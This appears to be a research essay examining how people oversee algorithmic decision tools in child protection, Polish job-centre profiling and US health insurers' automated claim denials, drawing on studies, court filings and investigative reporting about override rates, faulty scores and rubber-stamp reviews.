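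A high score may not justify a visit, even when it is accurate. Investigators had already seen 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, and another visit might achieve little. The tool estimates only how much risk a child faces, so the team has to judge how much an investigation would help.

### Why both findings can hold

Grimon and Mills think the score changed what workers paid attention to. If workers don't have to dig through years of files to judge how bad a family's history is, they can spend that time on what the new report adds. The meeting notes provide some support for this. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Harm fell mainly in cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and the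 tool made no measurable difference where the notes showed no such doubt.

If this is right, the Douglas County transcripts and the trial are compatible. Eiermann and colleagues looked for teams that reversed a decision after seeing the score, but a tool could improve decisions without producing many reversals if it changes which facts a team discusses. The flat relation between scores and investigations can't show that the Douglas County tool was useless, because the same relation accompanied better outcomes in the trial.

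When the teams saw the score may also have mattered. The Douglas County teams opened the tool after they had discussed the report and formed a view, which they then defended. In the trial county, the team heard the caller's full account read out, a worker looked up the score, and the team then deliberated. A score seen before the discussion has more chance to influence it. No one has tested this explanation, and the counties differ in other ways.

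The transcripts come from a randomised trial that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran in Douglas County. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the trial suggested that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Hospital data from the county might have shown whether the tool helped children there too, but Grimon and Mills point out that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what happened to them later. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. The tool was randomly assigned to a team for the day rather than to a family, so a family that was reported again could move from one group to the other. The Douglas County evidence is therefore useful for studying how staff talk and decide, but provides little information about whether children were safer.

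Grimon and Mills acknowledge a gap in the attention theory. They cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's history. If so, the effect came from the reminder, and the accuracy of the prediction hardly mattered. A trial that gave some teams the score and others a plain summary of the same files would help to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the prediction.

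Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to choose a milder response for some of the others. It had no effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

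Grimon and Mills also compared the workers' decisions with a rule that would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, workers with the tool did at least about as well, and forcing them to visit more high-scoring children was unlikely to improve results further. Human judgement did much better here than among the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

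The most likely reason is that the workers had important information from the caller and knew that the tool did not use it. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool's narrow set of inputs may have helped for this reason. Newer AI tools, including language models, could analyse the caller's account as well. These tools might predict better, but workers would then find it harder to tell what they themselves could add.

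### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Researchers had a rare chance to see what workers do when a score is wrong because of a software fault in Allegheny County. For some time after the county introduced its tool in August 2016, certain database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool treated some people who had records as having none. Apart from the fault, scores also shifted when the people involved in a case changed roles. Most of the scores that workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

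De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the screen should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. At that time the tool estimated both the risk of a new report and the risk of removal, and displayed the higher score. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", which workers could still override with a supervisor's approval.

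The workers did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 percent of the cases that carried the label, but 57 percent of those where the label was a mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. When a case should have carried the label, they were about equally likely to investigate it regardless of what the screen showed, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

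Later decisions by other staff suggest that the workers were right to do so. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. In the top band, they did correct for the error, but still investigated more than half of the mislabeled cases. This may be partly because screening out such a case required a supervisor's approval, while screening in a low-scoring case did not. Like bail judges, workers may also expect less blame for needless caution than for a missed danger.

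Workers could have produced these figures without noticing the fault, simply by reading the file and forming their own view. That would arguably be more reassuring, since a check that works only when people suspect an error would miss most errors. The scores still influenced decisions. The investigation rate for cases that met the criteria for the label rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent.

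De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the workers' success, though they could not vary any of these conditions to test them. The workers could open the original records, which were correct, and had time to read them. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation of its scores, which may have helped. If it had listed a family's past reports as zero, a worker might have noticed the error at once, or might have trusted the list and never opened the file.

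New staff will not have the same training as workers who learned to screen calls without a score. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants, and child protection workers tend to leave the profession quickly. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of experience among child abuse hotline workers, recommends that agencies with high turnover find ways to preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce algorithms. It is not yet known whether workers who have only ever screened with a score would have caught the errors in Allegheny County.

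### Race

Black children make up a much larger share of reports in Allegheny County than of its population, and the tool learns from the resulting records. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated everything in an *Extended Analysis* of that paper after the county supplied better data. The table gives their corrected figures for reports in which workers had a choice. The last row applies the same comparison to a stricter cut-off, using their counts of children in each risk group.

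| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues stress that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 17.9 points under the tool alone, compared with 7.1 points under the workers. This comparison is not quite fair because the tool alone would have investigated about 59 percent of these children, while the workers investigated about 47 percent. The bail research had the same problem with judges and solved it by comparing decisions at equal rates. The stricter cut-off would have investigated only about 27 percent of the children and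 still left a gap of 11.7 points. A cut-off that matched the workers' rate would therefore probably have produced a wider gap than theirs.

Most workers had not set out to narrow it. In a summary for GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, one of the researchers explained that the narrowing was mostly a side effect of judging each family's situation as a whole. Workers used old records to work out what was happening in a family and did not automatically count them against a parent. One said that a person's time in prison ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

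The corrected data reversed another result. The original paper had found the tool alone more accurate than workers using the tool, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the new analysis, workers using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the workers were not trying to predict removal, so it is unfair to judge them by how well they predicted it.

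Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, because the tool was not designed to work without people. They use reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They estimate that it narrowed the gap between Black and white children by 3.3 percentage points for investigations and by about 1.7 points, or nearly half, for removals within three months. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the tool recommends an investigation by default. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool.

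So the workers and the tool may each have reduced the racial disparity in the other's decisions or scores. The evidence for the workers' effect looks stronger. In Stapleton and colleagues' figures, the gap in workers' decisions narrowed by only 0.7 points after the tool was introduced, though the figures cover fewer years and do not adjust for other changes. Grimon and Mills also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children when workers had the tool, but their whole sample included only about 170 Black children.

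### When staff edit the inputs

Workers who cannot safely ignore an algorithm's output can sometimes change the inputs. Saxena and Guha spent two years at a private child welfare agency in Wisconsin, where they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The agency had to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool, which, unlike a hotline risk score, assesses children already in the agency's care. Caseworkers rate each child on 104 items, and an algorithm uses the ratings to recommend mental health services, set the level of foster care and calculate payments to the foster parents.

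Professionals used the original questionnaire to share information about a child. The state later tied foster parents' payments to the ratings, which were not designed for that purpose. The payment falls when a child's behaviour improves, so foster parents who help a child to recover lose income. The basic rate is low, and good foster homes are scarce. Caseworkers who feared that a placement would collapse therefore exaggerated the child's needs, and experienced staff taught newcomers how to do it without attracting attention. Some foster parents also pressed for higher ratings to match what they had received for an earlier child.

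Staff made other edits to account for things that the tool could not represent. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the past 30 days and had no place to record an expected crisis, so staff raised the child's ratings ahead of time. When CANS recommended a type of placement that had no vacancies, they changed the ratings to fit a home that did.

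Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labour of making a faulty system produce a usable answer. Caseworkers have about 20 cases each and lack the time for it, and it creates new problems. Some children went to therapy they did not need because their ratings had been inflated. The agency paid for the sessions, and its data no longer described the children's health accurately. The agency's programme director denied that staff were gaming the algorithm. The director saw CANS as, in effect, a policy, and said front-line staff had always had to interpret policy and "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". This argument resembles Lipsky's, but these workers exercised their discretion by entering ratings they knew to be wrong. The file therefore makes the child look sicker than they were and does not record the worker's decision.

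The same agency had built its own tool, which makes no predictions and which staff liked much better. Teams use it to rate a family in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and how much support the carers have, and supervisors watch for areas that get worse. The agency trained its staff in the ideas behind the ratings, set aside meetings for them and taught one person per team the scoring rules so that the others could concentrate on the family. Saxena and Guha report better outcomes in some cases, based on staff accounts and without a comparison group. Even with the tool, caseworkers who thought a family was ready to have its children back could lose in court to lawyers who, one supervisor complained, were not in the parents' home every month.

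## Polish job counsellors and a secret scoring rule

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help that person could apply for. Counsellors could change the profile but almost never did. They also entered most of the answers used to assign it. Like the Wisconsin caseworkers who rated children's needs, they could therefore influence a result without overriding it, although the government kept the scoring rule secret.

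### From 24 answers to a profile

Poland has job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, but they have never had enough help to offer, such as training or subsidised jobs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any such help in 2011.

A person's profile determined how much of this help they could get. People in profile II could get all of it. People in profile I, whom the ministry considered the most employable, mostly got job offers, with other help only in justified cases. People in profile III, supposedly the least employable, lost access to all the regular programmes. In theory they could use a few special ones, but hardly any job centres ran them. In return, they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*,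 2 percent of people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

The software worked from 24 items. It took eight from the job centre's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, length of unemployment, and any refused offers or missed appointments. The counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person was less employable.

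The software added the points into two scores, one for "distance from the labour market", which covered matters such as education and transport, and one for "readiness" to work, which covered motivation. It then combined the two scores and compared the total with fixed cut-offs. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) reports that a total above 22 points led to profile II and a total above 59 to profile III. The software also multiplied the scores by coefficients, which the invented example below leaves out.

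A woman of 52 left school early and has been out of work for more than two years.

| Answer | Source | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | Records | 1 |
| Aged 50 or over | Records | 5 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | Records | 8 |
| No foreign language | Records | 7 |
| Out of work for 24 months or more | Records | 6 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | Interview | 5 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | Interview | 4 |
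| Would not have registered if she had other insurance | Interview | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | Interview | 7 |
| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | Interview | 4 |
| Would take a minimum-wage job only under certain conditions | Interview | 1 |
| Total | | 52 |

Her records alone give her 27 points, which rules out profile I before the interview starts. Suppose that only one other question can add points, the one about when she could start work. She says she can start as soon as her sister is free to look after their mother, perhaps next week. If the counsellor ticks "immediately", she gets no more points and goes into profile II. If the counsellor ticks the answer for people who are unable to tell, she gets another 8 points and goes into profile III.

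### What a profile meant

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had decided in advance what share of people should fall into each profile, although by law the profile was supposed to match the help to the person's needs. The ministry first chose 20, 60 and 20 percent, and later 15, 70 and 15 percent, and its statistician adjusted the formula to produce those shares. The first version of the questionnaire and its points was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law. Civil servants and job-centre staff had settled the points in discussion, without any statistical analysis. Ministry officials gained most of the power that Bovens and Zouridis expected software designers to gain.

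The points had little to do with a person's chances of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), explain that similar tools in other countries usually predict whether someone will stay unemployed for a long time, which researchers can later check. The Polish tool was meant to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe. Its designers altered the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate. A person who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while someone out of work for between one and two years got only 2.

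The method suits a test of mathematical ability, because one ability affects the answers to all the questions. But a person's distance from the labour market does not affect their age or where they live. So even someone who knew how many points each answer earned could not have said what the total measured.

The formula also did not divide people in the intended proportions. Between 2015 and 2019, only about 2 percent were in profile I, while between 29 and 35 percent were in profile III, about twice the intended share.

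### Who knew the rule

The law named the three profiles, and a ministerial regulation listed the factors that counted, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements". Neither gave the questions or the points. In 2014 an online magazine published a leaked copy of the questionnaire and the ministry's manual for job-centre staff. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, asked for the algorithm in the summer of 2015. The ministry refused, and Panoptykon sued. On 5 April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information.

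The unemployed people who answered the questions knew the least about the profiling. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the lists of answers from them, arguing that they would lie to get services they had no right to. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) quotes one person who had gone through the interview without knowing it was for profiling and had to ask the researcher how many profiles there were. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against their profile.

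Counsellors knew more, because they saw every question and every possible answer, and the manual explained how the ministry interpreted some of the answers. For example, the ministry took naming any change one would make to get a job as a sign of the right attitude, and only "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the wrong one.

Most counsellors probably did not know the points. The staff manual leaked in 2014, but Niklas reports that the scoring rules became public only after the court's judgment, which suggests that the staff's materials did not include them. The exceptions were staff from eight job centres who had helped the ministry draft the questionnaire and its first set of points. Before 2016, an ordinary counsellor knew which inputs the software used and could guess which way many of them counted, but could not work out why one person was put in profile II and another in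 profile III. After the judgment, counsellors and the people they interviewed could look up the points, and some interviewees used them to game the result.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

In the first months of profiling, counsellors changed the software's result in only 0.58 percent of cases. Many knew they could, since 49.3 percent of them had done it at least once. In nearly a third of job centres, nobody had changed any profiles.

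Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, and a highlighted message warned them that the system registered all changes. The ministry could therefore check who had disagreed with the software and why. (A British immigration tool, described in a later section, has a similar asymmetry.) *Poland*, an article Niklas wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

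The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 they had an average of 234 unemployed people each. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day. Even a two-minute justification would have made the average interview more than a third longer.

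The need to give a reason cannot fully explain why Polish counsellors rarely disagreed with the system, since Kentucky's bail judges also had to give one and still often departed from the recommendation. But a judge could give a reason in two words, while Polish counsellors had to write a justification despite a heavy caseload, and the system recorded each disagreement.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. In a 2019 survey of one counsellor in each of 190 job centres, 9 percent never corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them, and another 24 percent usually did not. These counsellors had noticed what they took to be a mistake and left it in place, so this is not automation bias.

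The ministry nevertheless used the low override rate as evidence that the tool worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues show that it never properly tested whether the tool measured what it was supposed to. Instead, the ministry argued in internal reports that the classifications had not provoked mass opposition from job-centre staff, and it treated changes by counsellors as the sign of a wrong result. But it acknowledged in the same reports that counsellors avoided making changes. In late 2014 the ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of standard justifications to choose from. The share of changed profiles probably rose after that but stayed below 4 percent.

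The rate is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, in which 58 percent of counsellors said they usually or always corrected a profile that seemed wrong. They may have said this to look conscientious. They may also have seldom disagreed with the final profile, possibly because they had already influenced it through the answers they entered.

### Choosing the answers

The questions were phrased as open-ended, but the software accepted only the answers on its lists. One was what the person was able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, going abroad and working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one. Few people would think of all these unprompted. Many answers also came with conditions. Someone might agree to a long commute if the pay was good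 enough, and the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether that counted as a yes.

Counsellors also asked people what they were doing to find a job, and people had to name at least three activities from a list of eleven to get the ideal score of zero. Someone who mentioned only online adverts and help from friends would miss that score. The counsellor might well get a third activity by asking "Have you rung any employers?", but would move on if in a hurry.

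Some counsellors read the questions out as written, others put them into everyday language, and some skipped a question when they thought they knew the answer, but none left people to make sense of the questions without help. In the 2019 survey, 82 percent said that they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 percent said that people gave answers that weren't on the list at least that often.

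The questionnaire asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work and offered more than twenty options, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. People had mentioned both when the ministry tested the questionnaire in 2013. The designers also left out "other", probably because the software could not have processed it.

Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about three ways of dealing with a homeless applicant. The first was to tick the option that seemed closest. A counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the only obstacle was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. The second was to keep asking until the applicant mentioned a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. The third was to make sure the applicant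 ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score.

The option for people who were not convinced that they needed to work carried 8 points, the maximum, so a homeless person could lose access to training because of an attitude the counsellor had suggested. But Profile III could also help people. They did not have to look for work, which someone sleeping rough might have been unable to do, and they could keep their health insurance. Nobody could tell from the file whether a counsellor who steered a homeless person into Profile III meant to protect them or to be rid of them.

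### Why the override rate misses this

The override rate counts only the cases in which a counsellor rejected the software's result, and leaves out what the counsellor did to produce that result. In the example of the 52-year-old woman, the counsellor decides between profile II and profile III by choosing how to record one sentence about her sister. Either way, the system shows that the counsellor accepted the profile. A counsellor could decide every borderline case this way and still have an override rate of zero.

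The file does not help either, because it contains the answer the counsellor ticked, not what the person said. To measure this kind of discretion, researchers would have to record interviews and ask several counsellors to fill in the questionnaire for the same person. Without this, nobody can say how many profiles depended on the counsellor. The survey shows that rewording was very common, but a counsellor who rewords a question may only be trying to make it clear. The evidence that some counsellors aimed at a particular profile comes from interviews in a few job centres.

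Niklas also reports that many clerks accepted the computer's result as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

Polish counsellors probably understood their influence on the result less well than the Wisconsin caseworkers, who knew that higher ratings meant more money for foster parents. Before 2016, a counsellor who ticked "too much competition" changed the score, probably without knowing by how much.

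Job-centre staff also had discretion after the profiling, because there were too few places even for people who qualified. Job centres with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay as bonuses. One manager told staff to use the exception for "justified" cases to offer training to motivated people in profile I, because they were the most likely to find work. The manager called this "picking raisins". People in profile III got the least attention. Counsellors might see them only twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in profile II.

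### What shapes oversight

Research on why people defer to software has focused on the limits of human attention and judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that this research has neglected the setting in which staff work. She identifies four groups of factors that shape how staff oversee the Polish algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The ministry wanted uniform decisions but also told counsellors that the final decision was theirs, which might belong in the policy group. Caseloads and nervous supervisors might be organisational factors. Professionalism seems to include whether counsellors regard the classification as their own responsibility, and technology covers the green warning and the missing "other" option. The groups overlap, since the warning was on the screen because of a policy of monitoring changes.

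Training people to be more alert will therefore not be enough. It could help a counsellor who fails to notice a wrong profile, but not one who notices it and has no time to write the justification.

### The end of profiling

In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted it changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, and so to get little or no help.

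The decisive challenge came from Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, who took the rules to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that they violated the constitution because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the tool could use. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that moving the list of data into an act would have met this objection without closing the gap between the law and the algorithm. It also would not have given counsellors more time or made it easier for them to disagree. The government instead abolished profiling altogether, and job centres stopped using it in 2019.

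## Doctors who sign insurers' automated denials

In the United States, a health insurer can refuse to pay for a test or treatment that it considers medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, must review the claim first. The patient then gets a letter signed by that doctor. Like a Polish job counsellor, the doctor may reject the software's output. But by signing the letter, the doctor also tells the patient that someone with medical training has considered the case.

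### Why a doctor has to sign

An insurer may decide whether to cover care before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility, or after the bill arrives. Some denials, such as those for a lapsed policy, require no medical knowledge. But an insurer that calls care unnecessary is contradicting the doctor who examined the patient, so regulators expect another doctor to make that decision. They told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that insurers' medical directors should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policies and use their expertise.

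A nurse usually screens the claim, and a medical director then reviews it. Former insurance executives said processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Insurers paid many small claims without looking at them because a denial would have cost more than the bill.

### How Cigna made denials cheap

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, avoided this cost. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justified each one. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on a bill with the list and pays if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, who denies claims in batches with one electronic signature per batch. A former Cigna doctor said that denying fifty claims took about ten seconds.

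A 2014 proposal shows why speed mattered. Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test that can reveal damage from diabetes. It added the test to the list after officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would cost, so the denials would save money only if nobody spent much time on them.

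Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment. It said the system covers only about 50 low-cost services, pays 94 percent of claims automatically and matches codes without any algorithm or AI. It added that the patient has already had the treatment, the treating doctor can resubmit the claim with another code, and most patients pay nothing extra.

Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's report that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. If those were the other 6 percent, PxDx would have handled about 5 million claims in that time. The main dispute is over Cigna's statement that medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", because Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims.

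### What a doctor can check in 1.2 seconds

According to the internal records ProPublica saw, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. For 300,000 denials, that comes to about 100 hours of work by all the doctors together:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 300,000 denials = 1.2 seconds per denial.

Someone who reads four words a second gets through about five words in that time. A doctor might take in a name and a code, but could not open a file or find out why a colleague had ordered the test. Some reviews may have been much longer than the average, but not many. The 100 hours amount to 6,000 minutes, so the doctors could have given a full minute to at most 2 percent of the claims, with no time left for the rest.

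The number of denials provides a second check that does not depend on how Cigna measured time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours each weekday would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

Times this short show that the doctors did not review the files, but they do not show that the denials were wrong. If the list is medically sound and the codes are right, a careful reviewer might deny the same claims. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that many insurers, including Medicare, have rules that tie tests to diagnoses.

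A reviewer is most useful when the codes omit relevant facts. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. RACmonitor objects that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes the laboratory had received, so a coding error may have caused the denial, but a doctor who opened the file might have discovered that error too.

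Cigna publishes its coverage policies, so its medical directors could have known the PxDx rule thoroughly, but they lacked knowledge of the patients. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims did not even include the patient's gender. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but it sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and stopping to open files would have made a doctor look slow.

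### Predicting when a patient will go home

A second system, nH Predict, affects patients who are still receiving care. It is used in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. After leaving hospital, some patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages such stays for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers.

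nH Predict uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function they will regain and where they will go afterwards. The company explains the procedure in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

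But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the tool to help schedule their reviews, though they have the final say over the dates. The prediction can therefore matter even if the doctor never sees it. A patient predicted to leave on day 17 may face a review around then, while a patient with the same injury and a longer predicted stay may not.

Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated how insurers used such predictions. STAT (2024) later summarised one of their cases, that of an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a broken shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she was in severe pain and could barely push a walker.

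KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises the reporters' finding that UnitedHealth pressed staff to end payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. Managers reportedly told coordinators to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and in 2023 tightened the target to 1 percent. For the woman in Wisconsin, 1 percent would have been about four hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, coordinators would have more room in individual cases, but every extra day would still count against them. Formally, coordinators can extend a stay more easily than they can end it, because they need a doctor only for a denial, but a target like this could cancel that advantage.

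### What the lawsuits have brought out

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The rest of the case is mainly a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) allege that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the prediction, and that it cut off most of the named patients after about 8 to 19 days in care. Interpreting these figures would require knowing each patient's predicted stay. Even a close match would not settle whether doctors simply followed the prediction, because an accurate tool and an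 independent doctor would often agree. Patients who recovered much more slowly than predicted would provide a better test.

In its March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant coordinators and medical directors, but not the tool's source code, data or rules. The lawyers may therefore learn how staff were treated when they disagreed with the tool, but not exactly how it reached a prediction.

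The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The patients had until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members. Georgetown Law lists further scheduling orders up to 18 September, so the deadline may have moved.

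A suit against Cigna in California is at a similar stage. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let part of it proceed. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may struggle to tell whether PxDx was involved, since the denial letter carries a doctor's signature. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and that both sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class.

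The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) adds more internal evidence, drawn from over 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that by December 2022 UnitedHealthcare had a group studying whether machine learning could predict which cases patients would appeal and win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials or to find denials that nobody would contest.

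UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase is weak evidence against nH Predict, because the rate includes care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool.

### How often appeals succeed

The best recent figures come from the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), who examined requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and a companion report covers the two kinds of hospital. The table combines figures from MedCity News (2026), a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), and PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing-home medicine.

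| Type of facility | Requests UnitedHealthcare denied | Appealed denials reversed, all insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12.9% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 66% | 43% |
| Long-term hospital | 71% | 36% |

The 19 insurers together denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and 95 percent of the appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 requests, that makes 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Nobody challenged the other 984 denials, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99 percent, if none were. Bail researchers face a similar gap because they cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 95 percent is a poor guide to the denials nobody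 appealed. Some appeals may also succeed because the hospital sends documents that the first reviewer did not have.

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the nH Predict tool for admission decisions in May 2023, a year before these denials. If that is right, staff working without the tool still made denials that were almost always reversed on appeal.

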